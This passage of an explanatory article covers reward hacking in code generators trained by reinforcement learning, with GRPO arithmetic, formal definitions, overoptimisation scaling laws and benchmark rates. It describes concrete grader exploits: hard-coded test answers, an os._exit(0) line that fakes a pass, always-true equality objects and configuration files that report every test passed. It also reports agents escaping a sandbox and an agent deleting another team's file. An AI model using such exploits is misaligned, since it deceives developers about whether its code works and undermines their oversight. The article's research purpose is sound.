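# Reward hacking in code generators trained by reinforcement learning, and its detection with separate reward models

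## How a code generator is trained by reinforcement learning

A code generator is a language model that writes programs from a description in ordinary words. Its developers first train it on large amounts of existing text and code, then often train it further by reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes programs, an automatic procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make programs with high rewards more likely. Developers want good code, but the algorithm works only to increase the reward, which can rise while the code gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. One way to look for it is to score the same programs with several other models, each trained on a different quality of code, such as correctness, readability or security, and check where the scores differ. How much this comparison can reveal depends on how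 training uses the reward.

### One task, four programs

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The language model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a task, it assigns a probability to every possible program, so sampling from it repeatedly yields different programs.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses that variety. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced it as a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that needs less computation. PPO trains a second large network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the expectation. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 16, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

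Suppose four tests check the function on an ordinary list (3, 1, 2), a list with a repeated maximum (5, 5, 3), a list of negative numbers (−4, −1, −7) and a list of only two numbers (10, 20). A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all four and 0 otherwise.

| Program | Method | Tests passed | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the reward is the share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
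| A | Removes duplicates, sorts, takes the second from the top | 4 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| B | Sorts, takes the second from the top, duplicates included | 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |
| C | Goes through the list keeping the two largest distinct values, both starting at zero | 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |
| D | Sorts, takes the second from the bottom | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.41 |

The *advantage* of a program is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

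$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Here the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is 0.433 if the divisor is the group size, as in *expo* (2026), a paper on a GRPO variant. Program A therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and the other three get −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

The algorithm raises the probability of a program with a positive advantage and lowers that of a program with a negative one. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this change for a toy policy that has one adjustable number per possible answer. Each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. One GRPO step adds to each number the answer's advantage times the step size, divided by the group size. If the four programs start at 25% each and the step size is 1 (far larger than in practice), one step raises program A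 to about 37% and lowers each of the others to about 21%.

A real language model uses the same weights for every program it writes, so an update that makes program A more likely also makes similar programs more likely. In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an answer receives the advantage of the whole answer. If program A opens with a pointless comment, the tokens in that comment receive the same advantage as those in the line that removes the duplicates.

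The advantage also depends only on how a program's reward compares with the others in its group. If all four programs fail, or all four pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group in which most answers score the same contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of its answers are wrong.

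### The penalty for drifting away

Nothing so far keeps the policy near its starting point. Many developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, the *reference policy*, and charge the policy for moving away from it. In its plainest form, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

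where $x$ is the task, $y$ a program, $\pi$ the current policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the current policy puts more of its probability on programs that the reference policy would seldom write. People in the field often call it a distance, loosely, as Lambert concedes in a correction to his own lectures: the divergence from one policy to another generally differs from the divergence in the opposite direction.

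Suppose the reference policy gives each of the four programs a probability of 25%, and training raises A to 85% and lowers the others to 5% each. The divergence is 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.25) + 3 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25), or about 0.80. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04, which would make the penalty 0.03 in this example. DeepSeek-AI set it to 0.001, for a penalty of 0.0008. The average reward, by comparison, rises from 0.25 to 0.85. Real programs have many tokens and the divergence accumulates over them, so this example understates the penalty, but it shows how small the penalty can be. The penalty would also be the same if training had raised program D to 85% instead of A.

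GRPO estimates the divergence token by token and includes it in the training objective as a separate term, so the advantages in the table depend only on the reward. Older PPO recipes subtract the divergence from the reward instead.

The reference policy is different from the policy that wrote the current group of programs. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 answers at a time and trained on them in 16 batches, so by the last batch the policy had changed from the version that produced the answers. To correct for this, GRPO weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the version that produced it. It clips this ratio to keep a single batch from moving the policy too far. Clipping does not limit how far the policy can move over many batches, so GRPO uses the KL penalty for that.

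DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model in its KL penalty with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the penalty measured recent drift but not the total distance from the original model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes the KL penalty as the most popular restraint in training on human preferences as of 2026, but notes that many developers switch it off when the reward comes from something checkable, such as a test.

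### Reward from running the code

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. DeepSeek-AI rewarded code this way, using a compiler and a fixed set of test cases for each problem. Such a *unit-test reward* can be all-or-nothing, as in the fourth column of the table, or the share of tests passed. The share seems more informative, especially on hard problems where no program in the group passes every test and the all-or-nothing reward therefore produces no update.

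Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards with everything else held constant. They trained three base models for 768 updates each, sampling 16 programs per problem and using no KL penalty, and repeated one comparison with a second algorithm. The share-of-tests reward ranged from 0.3 percentage points better to 2.2 worse on the chance that a single sampled program passes all tests. It was about two points worse in all four comparisons on *pass@16*, the chance that at least one of 16 programs passes.

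Their explanation is that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to correct. The last column of the table shows the same problem. Program D solves a different problem and passes two tests only because the second-smallest of three distinct numbers is also the second-largest, yet it gets half the full reward. Program B is one small edit away from correct but gets an advantage of zero, so training makes it neither more nor less likely. A reward based on running the code can therefore still be a crude measure of what the developers want.

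### Reward from a learned model

The alternative is a *reward model*: a trained network that reads a task and a program and returns a number meant to express how good the program is. It does not run the program. Developers usually build one from a language model and train it on pairs, each consisting of a better and a worse program for the same task, with a formula that goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, write it for code as follows. If the model gives the better program $c^+$ the score $r(c^+)$ and the worse program $c^-$ the score $r(c^-)$, the probability that the first is better is

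$$P(c^+ \succ c^-) = \sigma\big(r(c^+) - r(c^-)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(c^+) - r(c^-))}}$$

Suppose an early version of the reward model gives program A a score of 2.1 and program B a score of 0.9. The formula turns the difference of 1.2 into a probability of 0.77 that A is the better program. The *Bradley–Terry loss* is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.26. If the scores had been swapped, the probability would have been 0.23 and the loss 1.46. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the scores of better and worse programs apart.

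The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave each probability unchanged. A score of 2.1 therefore can't be interpreted by itself, and the scores of two separately trained reward models don't share a zero point or a unit.

Zhu and colleagues took the pairs from an earlier training run with unit tests, counting programs that passed every test as better and programs that failed any as worse. They added programs written for a different problem as further bad examples. Their reward model learns to predict test results without running tests. Because it doesn't run the code, it might score broken code highly, so they check the syntax first and give any program that fails a reward of zero, which is lower than the reward for any valid program.

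In GRPO, four correct programs get the same unit-test reward and cause no update. A learned reward model will almost always give them slightly different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges the difference. If three programs score 2.00 and the fourth scores 2.01, the fourth receives an advantage of +1.73, the same as program A received for being the only correct program in its group. Training therefore reinforces whatever raised the fourth program's score, such as a naming habit or a longer comment, as strongly as it reinforced program A's correctness. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Li, Woo and colleagues also analyse, leaves out the division, so the fourth program's advantage would be only 0.0075.

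### Why developers want learned rewards for code

A model that predicts test outcomes can be useful because good tests are scarce. Most come from programming contests, and Zhu and colleagues count 13,000 problems in one well-known collection and 25,000 training problems in another. Language models can write more problems and tests, though of somewhat lower quality. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with unit-test rewards, it averaged 37.0% on four benchmarks after training on 24,000 verified contest problems, and 33.5% after training on a large synthetic collection. The problems differed as well as the tests, so the comparison does not show that the tests caused the difference.

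*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) adds that test feedback requires code that runs on its own, while most real code depends on other files, libraries and services. In languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, the compiler works on whole modules, so most code can't be tested by running a single snippet. Training only on code that can be tested therefore limits the training data to contest puzzles.

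A program can pass tests of its inputs and outputs and still be slow, unreadable or open to attack. Paul and colleagues therefore trained reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of code samples covering functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Many of the pairs came from public code repositories, where the version after a developer's improvement was treated as better than the version before it. Speed and memory use can be measured by running the program, though timings are noisy outside a controlled environment, but readability can't be measured with a test suite.

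Learned reward models, however, have a poor record in training. DeepSeek-AI did not use them for reasoning tasks, including code, because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale runs. Zhu and colleagues report the same problem with earlier reward models for code.

### Judging and using a reward model outside training

The standard measure of a reward model is its *preference accuracy*, the share of program pairs in which it gives the better program the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. Zhu and colleagues drew random pairs of one correct and one incorrect program from a training run, and their model scored the correct program higher in 87.9% of them. Correct programs scored 10.9 on average and incorrect ones 3.8, but the model still misranked some pairs because the two ranges overlap.

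A reward model's accuracy depends as much on the pairs used to test it as on the model itself. On Paul and colleagues' benchmark, the same reward model scored 87.4% on pairs that differ in correctness and 61.3% on pairs that differ in speed, which it had not been trained to judge.

A reward model can also improve results without reinforcement learning. In *best-of-n selection*, a fixed policy writes n programs, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 8 and an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model as the policy, Zhu and colleagues raised the share of Python problems solved on one benchmark from 30.7% to 34.8%. On 467 contest problems, their reward model took 0.31 seconds per problem to choose among eight programs, while a rival method that writes and runs its own tests took 3.20 seconds.

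Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so an error in the reward model can only pick the wrong program out of eight that the policy would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the policy, so an error can also affect the programs it writes later. DeepSeek-AI's run scored 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, more than five million in total, and updated the policy at each step.

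## What counts as reward hacking in code

Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for different things, from a program that stores the test answers to an attack on the machine that runs the tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly. This definition covers the obvious cases, but it leaves unclear whether a wrong program that passes by luck counts as reward hacking, or a policy that writes faster but less readable code.

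More exact definitions need two terms: the *proxy reward*, which is the measurable score developers train the policy on, and the *true objective*, which is what they want from the code. For example, passing unit tests is a proxy for working code.

### A reversed ranking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare policies by their average reward, written $J$. A proxy and a true objective are *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite ways:

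$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

One example from the literature is a cleaning robot whose owner wants three rooms clean and values them equally. The proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2.

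The task of finding the second-largest distinct number works the same way. The proxy is the share of the four tests that a program passes, and the true objective is 1 for a program that is right for every list and 0 otherwise. Of the four programs described earlier, only A is right. A fifth program, E, recognises the four test lists, returns a stored answer for each and returns zero for any other list.

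| Policy | Proxy reward (average share of tests passed) | True objective (share of programs that are right) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy: A, B, C and D, 25% each | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Always B | 0.75 | 0 |
| A 25%, D 75% | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Always A | 1 | 1 |
| Always E | 1 | 0 |
| A 60%, E 40% | 1 | 0.60 |

"Always B" scores higher than the mixture of A and D on the proxy but lower on the true objective. The share of tests passed is therefore hackable, even though program B contains only an ordinary mistake.

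Such pairs are easy to find. B's proxy score is halfway between those of D and A, so B ties with an even mixture of the two. On the true objective, B ties with D. Any mixture of D and A that contains some A, but less than half, therefore scores lower than B on the proxy and higher on the true objective. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in environments with a finite number of states and actions, the set of all policies always contains a reversed pair unless the two measures rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

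By this standard almost any practical reward for code is hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but particularly strict, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. The definition counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true value, which training on the proxy would seldom find. Skalse and colleagues also point out that a proxy can be hackable without any hacking happening. The definition is therefore more useful for identifying a risky reward than for judging whether a particular training run has gone wrong.

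### A proxy that starts out good

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin with how developers choose a proxy. Usually they pick something that tracks what they want in the behaviour they have seen so far. The definition therefore has a starting point, a base policy, which for a code generator is the reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true objective across the programs that the reference policy writes. For a policy that writes one complete program per task, with $p(y)$ as the proxy reward of program $y$ and $t(y)$ as its true value, the condition is

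$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{p(y)-\bar p}{\sigma_p}\cdot\frac{t(y)-\bar t}{\sigma_t}\right] > 0$$

where the averages and standard deviations are those of the reference policy's programs. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy ends up with a lower true value than the reference policy: $J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives normally. When trained on average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway on-ramps, which let the motorway traffic move freely but left the cars behind them stuck. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so data from normal driving did not show that the correlation could fail this way.

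In the table, the correlation between tests passed and correctness is 0.82 under the reference policy. If training produces a policy that always writes E, the share of correct programs falls from 0.25 to zero, which is reward hacking. The correlation could not reflect this because the reference policy never wrote anything like E.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a correlation can be relied on. If $r$ is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

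$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, like the KL divergence, but it grows much faster when the policy concentrates on programs that the reference policy seldom wrote. In the earlier example, where training raises A from 25% to 85%, $\chi^2$ is 1.92, and the bound guarantees that the share of correct programs rises by at least about 0.18, while the actual rise is 0.60. If the reference policy wrote E once in a thousand attempts and training made the policy write nothing else, $\chi^2$ would be 999, and the bound would be so far below zero that it would guarantee nothing.

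The definition held up in all five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, and training on the proxy without a penalty pushed the true reward below its starting level. In the one setting that used a language model, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. That "true" reward was itself the score of a larger reward model. They did not train on it directly because they found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation.

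### Where the two definitions disagree

Without program E, the share of tests passed is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. It is not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the policy with the highest proxy reward always writes A. Laidlaw and colleagues also exclude rewards that never tracked the true objective. For example, if a developer reversed the sign of the reward by mistake, training would make the code worse. The reversed reward would be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but Laidlaw and colleagues would call it a bad proxy from the start.

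A tie produces the opposite disagreement. "Always A" and "always E" both earn a proxy reward of 1, so these two policies are not a reversed pair, although one is perfect and the other useless. Laidlaw and colleagues compare "always E" with the reference policy instead, and count it. (Skalse and colleagues would find a reversal by comparing "always E" with a policy that writes A 99% of the time and D otherwise.)

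The last row of the table is the most awkward case for code. The policy writes program A 60% of the time and program E, which contains stored test answers, 40% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, because the policy is better than the reference policy, but its developers would surely want to know about the stored answers.

Both definitions use averages over everything a policy writes, so neither can be used to label a single program, and neither mentions intention. Researchers who have to label individual programs therefore write their own working definitions. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instructs a language model judge to look for responses that manipulate the evaluation to appear successful, and to rate each response from 0 to 10, with 7 for one that makes little genuine attempt at the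 task. This is practical, but it relies on a judgement about what counts as a genuine attempt instead of a measurable fall in quality.

### Exploiting the score and exploiting the environment

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two sources of reward hacking. One is a flawed reward, which the policy earns within the rules by doing something the developers did not want. The other is a hole in the system around a reasonable reward, which lets the policy skip the task. For code, a *score exploit* is a program that gets an undeservedly high score from a scoring procedure that is working as designed. An *environment exploit* is a program that interferes with the procedure, for instance by changing the test files.

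Developers fix a score exploit by changing what they reward, and an environment exploit by fixing the flaw in the environment. The choice of reward also limits what a policy can exploit. A learned reward model scores code as text without running it, so a command that would stop the test process never executes. A policy trained only on a learned score has no test process to attack, but one trained on a mixture of tests and learned scores can exploit either.

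Environment exploits vary widely. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning, and suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily generalize it from one problem to another. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a far more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline sandbox, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

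*AI Finds A Way* calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about an older distinction between tampering with a reward and gaming it. They note that a reward could in principle penalise tampering, and tampering would then score well only if the reward were flawed.

### Bugs, noise and trade-offs

Code can be bad, and its score wrong, without reward hacking. Program C's failure on negative numbers is an ordinary bug. If the developers had forgotten the test with negative numbers, programs A and C would both pass every test, and training would make both more likely. If the policy ended up writing each one half the time, the bug would be twice as common, but so would correct programs, which would rise from 25% to 50%.

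Now suppose a learned reward model scores C slightly higher than A because of its style, and training continues until the policy writes only C. The share of correct programs falls to zero, which is reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. C is the same program in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the code alone whether reward hacking occurred and also has to know what training did.

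A noisy reward gives wrong scores at random. If the test machine reverses one verdict in ten, a correct program earns 0.9 on average and an incorrect one 0.1. This slows learning but doesn't change the ranking of policies. The noise becomes exploitable only if a program can influence it. For example, if the machine sometimes records a pass when a program times out, an incorrect program can earn more by running slowly.

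A trade-off between criteria is harder to distinguish from reward hacking. Suppose training for speed raises a policy's average speed rating from 5 to 8 and lowers its readability rating from 7 to 5. If the developers care equally about both, the total rises from 12 to 13 and the trade-off is reasonable. If readability counts double, the total falls from 19 to 18 and the same result counts as reward hacking. The developers can't tell which it is from the ratings alone, so they have to state how much readability is worth to them, preferably before they see the results.

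### Five hard cases

**Hard-coded test outputs.** Program E is the standard example. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which an agent can easily hard-code test cases or edit the test files. Editing the files is an environment exploit. Hard-coding is mostly a score exploit, since the tests run properly but cover too few inputs, though a policy may have to read a file it should not have seen to learn the answers. Stored answers are not always a hack. A function that returns the number of days in a month can reasonably look them up, because twelve answers and a rule for leap years cover the whole task. Program E, however, stores four answers for a task with an unlimited number of possible lists.

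**A program that exits before the tests run.** *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a Python program that begins with `os._exit(0)`. This line ends the process with exit code zero, which by convention means success. A grader that checks only the exit code records a pass even though no tests have run, while one that counts passed tests finds none and gives no reward. Whether the hack succeeds therefore depends on the grader, but the program doesn't do the task in either case.

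A Python test typically checks whether the returned value equals the right answer, and Python lets an object define what "equals" means. A program can therefore return an object whose comparison method always returns true. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* also counts this as a hack, along with a configuration file that makes the testing tool report every test as passed. The configuration file plainly attacks the environment. The always-equal object is a less clear case, because every test runs and the flaw is that the test leaves the comparison to the program being tested. The true value is zero either way, so both formal definitions treat it like program E.

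**Wrong code with reassuring comments.** Program D, which returns the second-smallest number, could include a comment saying that it handles duplicates and negative values correctly. The comment has no effect on a unit test, but a learned reward model may give the program a higher score because of it. This is a score exploit, since the comment can raise the score without changing what the program does. If the reference policy mostly wrote such comments above code they described accurately, they would have been a fair sign of quality until training produced them regardless of the code. The judge in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* is told to disregard what a response claims about itself and look at what it does. A single false comment may be an ordinary mistake, so a rise in such comments as the score rises is stronger evidence of reward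 hacking.

**Correct code that nobody can maintain.** A program may return the right answer for every input and still be so tangled that no one can safely change it. If the developers wanted only correct answers, they got them. If they also wanted maintainable code, a reward based only on tests omitted that goal, and whether this is reward hacking depends on whether the gain in correctness outweighs the loss in maintainability. Most people would hesitate to call such a program a cheat, and the judge's instructions give little reason to, since the program completes the task. Laidlaw and colleagues would still count the training run as reward hacking if the overall value of the code fell below that of the reference policy's code. Reward models for separate criteria should help here, because a readability score can fall while every test still passes.

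### How often current models do it

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker that includes a benchmark for reward hacking. According to Faisal, Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
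| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the same figures for the models at the top and bottom. Gray Swan's own announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the OpenAI and Anthropic models with the lowest rates, and lists slightly different versions. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is much too large to be due to sampling error.

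Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among Gray Swan's clients, and says its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The client list doesn't suggest an obvious bias, since it includes the developers of the two lowest-ranked models as well as the highest, but the board seat is a reason to want the result repeated elsewhere.

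The benchmark also classes more behavior as reward hacking than either formal definition does, including crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The deletion is harmful and may well satisfy the literal request, but there is no reference policy to compare it with, and it need not involve a flaw in a score.

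The main limitation of these rates is that they describe finished models working as agents. They don't show how often a policy wrote such programs during training, or whether those programs earned higher rewards than legitimate ones. A low rate in a finished model could mean that there was never any reward hacking, or that the developer found a lot of it in training and removed it before release.

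## How a policy learns to exploit a learned score for code

A reward model is most reliable on programs that resemble its training data. On other programs its scores can be far off, and some are too high. The policy learns to exploit these errors without intending to, because training reinforces an overrated program as strongly as one that deserves the same score. In the next batch, the policy writes more programs like the overrated one, some with a stronger form of the feature that raised its score, and the process repeats.

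Suppose the task is to find the second-largest distinct number, and a reward model in effect gives 2 points for a correct program plus half a point for each comment about an edge case. It could have learned this from training pairs in which the better programs had more comments. If the reference policy writes at most two such comments per program, the reward model still ranks every correct program above every wrong one, because correct programs score at least 2 and wrong ones at most 1. But if training leads the policy to write six such comments, a wrong program scores 3, more than a correct program with none.

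The comments don't make the code worse by themselves, because a correct program with six comments scores 5. But on a hard task, where every program in the group is wrong, only comments raise the score, so the update makes comments more likely without improving correctness. Quality falls when the feature that raises the score also makes mistakes more likely. For example, a reward model that gives long programs higher scores trains the policy to write longer code, which has more places for a bug.

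### Quality plus error

In the simplest model, the score is the program's quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the highest-scoring of 16 programs raises the expected score by 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality and error have equal variance, so each accounts for half of this gain. The chosen program therefore has an expected quality of 1.25, compared with 1.77 if the selection were based on quality itself.

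Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. With both means at zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

| Standard deviation of the error | Expected score of the best of 16 | Expected quality of that program |
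|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 |

A less accurate reward model gives higher scores to worse programs, so a high score doesn't show that selection has helped.

Selecting from more programs still improves quality in this model. With an error of standard deviation 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 programs has an expected score of 4.58 and an expected quality of 2.29. The model therefore explains why a score exaggerates progress, but not why the code would get worse, which requires a different kind of error.

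### Rare but very large errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider *heavy-tailed* errors, where the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose quality is still normal, but the probability of an error above x falls only as 1/x². A score of 10 then almost always comes from the error, because an error that large occurs about once in a hundred programs, while a quality of even 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million. Programs that score above 10 have an expected quality of about 0.2, whereas with normal errors a score of 10 would imply a quality of 5. For programs that score above 100, the expected quality is about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed errors of this sort, the expected quality of high-scoring programs returns to the average as the required score rises.

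They also show that the KL penalty can't prevent this. In the same example, the reference policy writes a program with an error above 1,000 about once in a million attempts. A policy that writes such programs once in a hundred attempts raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. A policy that instead writes programs with an error above a million once in ten thousand attempts gains at least 100 with a divergence of about 0.002, so exploiting more extreme errors requires less divergence.

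If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead lets quality rise indefinitely. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined two reward models for chat, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that a chat model writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, while its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

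This is reassuring about extreme errors, at least in chat, but the assumption of independence is doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues concede. In the example with the comments, the error grows with a feature of the program the policy controls, so it isn't independent of the program. The policy can exploit the score this way without any single error being enormous.

### The rise and fall of true quality

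In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied how true quality changes as a policy optimises a learned score, and most later work starts from the curves they published. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true objective and called its score the *gold* reward. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from the gold model and optimised policies against the proxies. The tasks were general text instructions, not code.

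With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α sets the initial gain and β sets how fast it erodes. Both have different values for the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be a gain of 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and at $d = 5$ the gain would be gone. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Training past the peak is *overoptimisation*: the proxy score generally continues to rise while the gold reward falls.

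Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so their curves fell more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one but peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty acted like stopping early. It held the policy at an earlier point on the same curve without raising the curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

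They attribute the fall in gold reward mostly to answers (programs, in the case of code) that lie outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Ordinary noise, as in the quality-plus-error model, only makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the formula is less well established than the rise and fall it describes.

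Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of preference data without finding a clean rule for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined that effect again, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons on questions that included some code. The highest gold reward a proxy could deliver grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root increases only 1.4-fold when the number of comparisons rises from 600 to 300,000. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well in their main experiment, but growth in proportion to the data, or to its square root, fitted much worse. They tested best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, but left training an actual policy to future work.

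### AceCodeRM

Researchers can run code, which gives them a better check than a gold reward model. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained AceCodeRM, an early reward model for code, on pairs of programs built from test results. A language model wrote about 20 tests for each question, and the researchers discarded the tests that a stronger model's solution failed. They sampled 16 programs per question and paired two if the better one passed more than 80% of the tests and led the other by more than 40 percentage points.

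The reward model's training data excluded programs that passed no tests, because many of these had failed only through a small syntax error or a missing package. The reason is sensible, but the exclusion leaves the reward model without examples of code that doesn't run at all, which a policy can easily write during training.

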